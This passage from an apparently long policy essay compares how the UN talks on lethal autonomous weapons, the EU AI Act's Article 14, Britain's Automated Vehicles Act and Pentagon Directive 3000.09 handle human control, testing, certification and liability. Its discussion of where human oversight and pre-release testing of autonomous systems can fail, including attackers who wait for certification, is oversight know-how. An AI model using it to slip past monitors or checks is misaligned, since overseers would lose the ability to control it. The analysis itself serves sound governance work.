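Amoroso and Tamburrini drew a similar line for the Brimstone missile. The definition would cover a missile sent to find any tank in a kill box, but not a salvo at an identified column of tanks. A drone in Ukraine that only follows the vehicle its pilot has marked would also fall outside it, though one that can look for a replacement when it loses that vehicle would probably be covered.

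United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the machine-made transcript for 1 September, records a disagreement among delegates about whether a weapon counts as autonomous if people choose its target but not when it strikes. One proposal would exclude a weapon from the definition only if people had determined both the target and the moment of engagement. Israel objected that people have already made the critical judgment once they have determined the target. China noted that passively triggered weapons have existed since the First World War, and that their operators cannot know beforehand when they will fire.

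Norway wanted people to have determined the circumstances of the engagement. Singapore thought this impossible, because the weather may change and the enemy may do something unexpected. It suggested instead that planners take account of the circumstances they anticipate.

Israel's argument is convincing when the strike follows within seconds, as with most of the drones in Ukraine. It is much weaker when the strike comes several hours later, because the crew of the chosen tank may have surrendered by then. Singapore's wording at least prompts planners to consider this possibility, but planning would not enable the weapon to detect a surrender.

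The definition also makes it harder to know what to certify. Earlier drafts covered "functionally integrated" components, but the final text covers components "operating together". The chair said the meaning was the same. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) disputes this with the example of a network in which one sensor captures data, an analytical program processes it and a weapon elsewhere attacks. The next attack may use different parts for each job, so nobody can always tell in advance which combination makes up the weapon. Testers who certify each part separately could miss failures that arise only when the parts work together.

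### What the final report left out

The chair had planned to finish on Friday 4 September. That afternoon he proposed stopping the clock, and the talks ran into the early hours of Saturday.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the statement in the talks' report that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But it criticizes the report for no longer referring to design and development or to ethical considerations, and for covering only the law of war instead of all international law. It blames these losses on Russia, the United States and other governments that insisted on changes.

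In December the group had written that its measures "must be taken into account in the design, development, and use" of autonomous weapons. The report oddly drops "design" and "development", even though it relies heavily on limits set beforehand and a commander can set a time limit only if the weapon has been built with a timer. The report still addresses design to some extent. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a meeting the following week, the chair describes the report as including measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life.

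Predictability was removed from the text twice. In an early version, states were asked to ensure that a weapon's effects were predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for using it. Human Rights Watch objected when the December version left this out. By July it was back as a requirement on how the weapon operates, and the ICRC urged governments to keep it. The final report contains none of the four terms.

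Some delegations had argued that these terms have no agreed meaning in the law of war, according to the United Nations transcript for 3 September. They had a point, because a demand for "adequate" reliability without a number or a test is easy to meet on paper. Still, a commander who limits a weapon to one hour and one valley must also know what it will do there. The July draft prohibited using weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires, but that rule applies to each use. A predictability requirement would have given testers something to examine before the weapon reached a commander.

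The chair also softened a related paragraph. In December the group wanted states to ensure that commanders and operators understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. The draft of 3 September required states only to ensure that people *could* understand them, so an accurate manual might be enough even if nobody had read it. The chair made this change because actual understanding seemed difficult to guarantee.

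The draft had become stricter on changes to the mission by the start of the final session. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarises it as ensuring that only a human can change the weapon's target and mission parameters. Turkey accepted the paragraph on the understanding that a weapon could still act autonomously within parameters a human had authorised earlier, for example to navigate or protect itself. It added that references to human control should not be read as requiring constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The December text is consistent with this reading because its "and/or" already allowed a weapon that nobody could control after launch.

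The week after the group adopted the report, Austria said the result was well below its expectations. It regretted the deletion of important paragraphs and the fundamental changes that a few delegations had proposed at the last minute. On 3 September, during the negotiations, it had also regretted the loss of a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The chair had removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened obligations states already had.

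Russia welcomed the report but saw no need for additional restrictions. It called human control important and wanted each state to decide the forms and methods of that control. Different weapons need different forms of control, as Amoroso and Tamburrini's five levels illustrate. But if each state also sets its own minimum, a government could count a timer as human control, and other governments would have no agreed standard for objecting.

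On 21 November 2026, the convention's review conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draw up an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. According to the legal news site Jurist, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it.

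### Three regimes with their own checks

The AI Act, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act and the Pentagon's directive each specify more fully than the UN text what developers must demonstrate and to whom.

| Text | Evidence before release | Who checks it | Who answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN draft, December 2025 | Testing, realistic simulation and a legal review | Each state, for its own weapons | States and individuals |
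| EU AI Act | Risk management, testing, documentation and oversight measures | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body | The provider and the deployer |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Evidence that the car can drive itself safely and legally | The British government | The authorised company or the licensed operator |
| Directive 3000.09 | Verification and realistic testing | Pentagon testers, lawyers and senior officials | Mainly commanders and operators |

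### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Military systems are exempt, and cars fall mainly under separate vehicle legislation. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to carry out, or both.

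This choice allows less than the similar "and/or" in the UN draft. Under Article 14, even a built-in measure must help a person oversee the system, for example through a clear display or a stop button that brings it to a safe state. A provider could not comply by replacing the person with a timer. The amount of oversight can vary, because the measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

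The article gives people the ability to intervene but requires no evidence that they will do it well. Providers must help overseers stay aware of automation bias, and deployers must choose people with the right competence, training and authority. Neither has to show that overseers catch a minimum share of errors. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers let through a dangerous command that they had the power to refuse.

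A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration and border control. The second check adds less protection if the same resemblance misleads both people.

Other articles require providers to manage risks, test the system against measures chosen beforehand, document its design and ensure it keeps logs. The Act does not make these requirements stricter when human oversight is weaker, whereas ISO 26262 does so for cars. Most providers of stand-alone systems assess their own compliance. Outside bodies check some biometric systems and AI in products that already needed outside certification. Providers can also have planned changes to a learning system assessed in advance, much as the FDA allows for medical devices.

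A provider or deployer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. People injured by a defective system can seek compensation under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software and do not require proof of negligence. Those rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but that year EU legislators agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

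### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Under the Automated Vehicles Act, a car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The government must set safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is close to a test of whether design can match a good operator. The standard is harder to meet than the average-driver benchmark in Waymo's crash comparisons, and harder to measure.

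The government authorises the vehicle and holds one company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for keeping it up to standard. That company must be of good repute and in sound financial condition. Some cars will carry a "user-in-charge", who may have to take over. The user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, but becomes responsible again a set period after the car signals them to take control. Designers must also make the car handle the situation safely if the person does not respond, which matters because drivers vary widely in how quickly they take over.

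On journeys without a user-in-charge, the Act requires a licensed operator to detect problems and deal with them, so people remain responsible for the trip even though there is no driver. If all of an operator's cars sent requests for help at once, as Waymo's did in San Francisco, the operator would be accountable for the resulting delay.

The British government can fine a self-driving car company, order it to correct a fault, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation, rather than prosecute it for each red light as it would a driver. A self-driving car counts as driving legally if its risk of committing traffic offences is acceptably low. The regulator could therefore act against a fleet that kept passing stopped school buses, even if it had injured nobody.

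Withholding safety information from the regulator, or giving it false information, is a crime, with heavier penalties when someone dies or is seriously injured. The offence is meant to deter conduct like Cruise's false report about the dragged pedestrian. Under a separate 2018 law, a self-driving car's insurer compensates the people the car injures and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. In June 2025 the government said it would bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, so the full scheme has no track record yet.

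### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The American government has explained that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. An off-the-loop weapon can therefore comply.

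The directive requires more design evidence than the UN text does. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. Singh's results on attackers who wait for a certificate suggest why this matters, although even a demanding test cannot include a trick the enemy is saving for later. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. If its behaviour changes, for instance through machine learning, it must be tested again.

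The directive requires approval from three senior officials for most weapons that select their own targets, both before development begins and before the armed forces receive them. It exempts certain defensive weapons with a human supervisor, such as those that protect occupied bases and ships from sudden or massed attacks, though these still need testing and a legal review. The exemption makes sense for urgent defence, but it means these weapons get less scrutiny because a human supervises them. In 2003, crews supervising Patriot, a similar defensive weapon, still shot down friendly aircraft.

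Everyone who checks a weapon under the directive works for the department that wants to use it. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior officials' review but not the legal review. Congress requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, but it does not approve individual weapons.

The directive requires those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. It gives victims no right to compensation and makes no manufacturer liable. A commander who relied in good faith on a faulty test report could reasonably deny blame for the deaths that followed, and the directive does not specify who should be held responsible instead.
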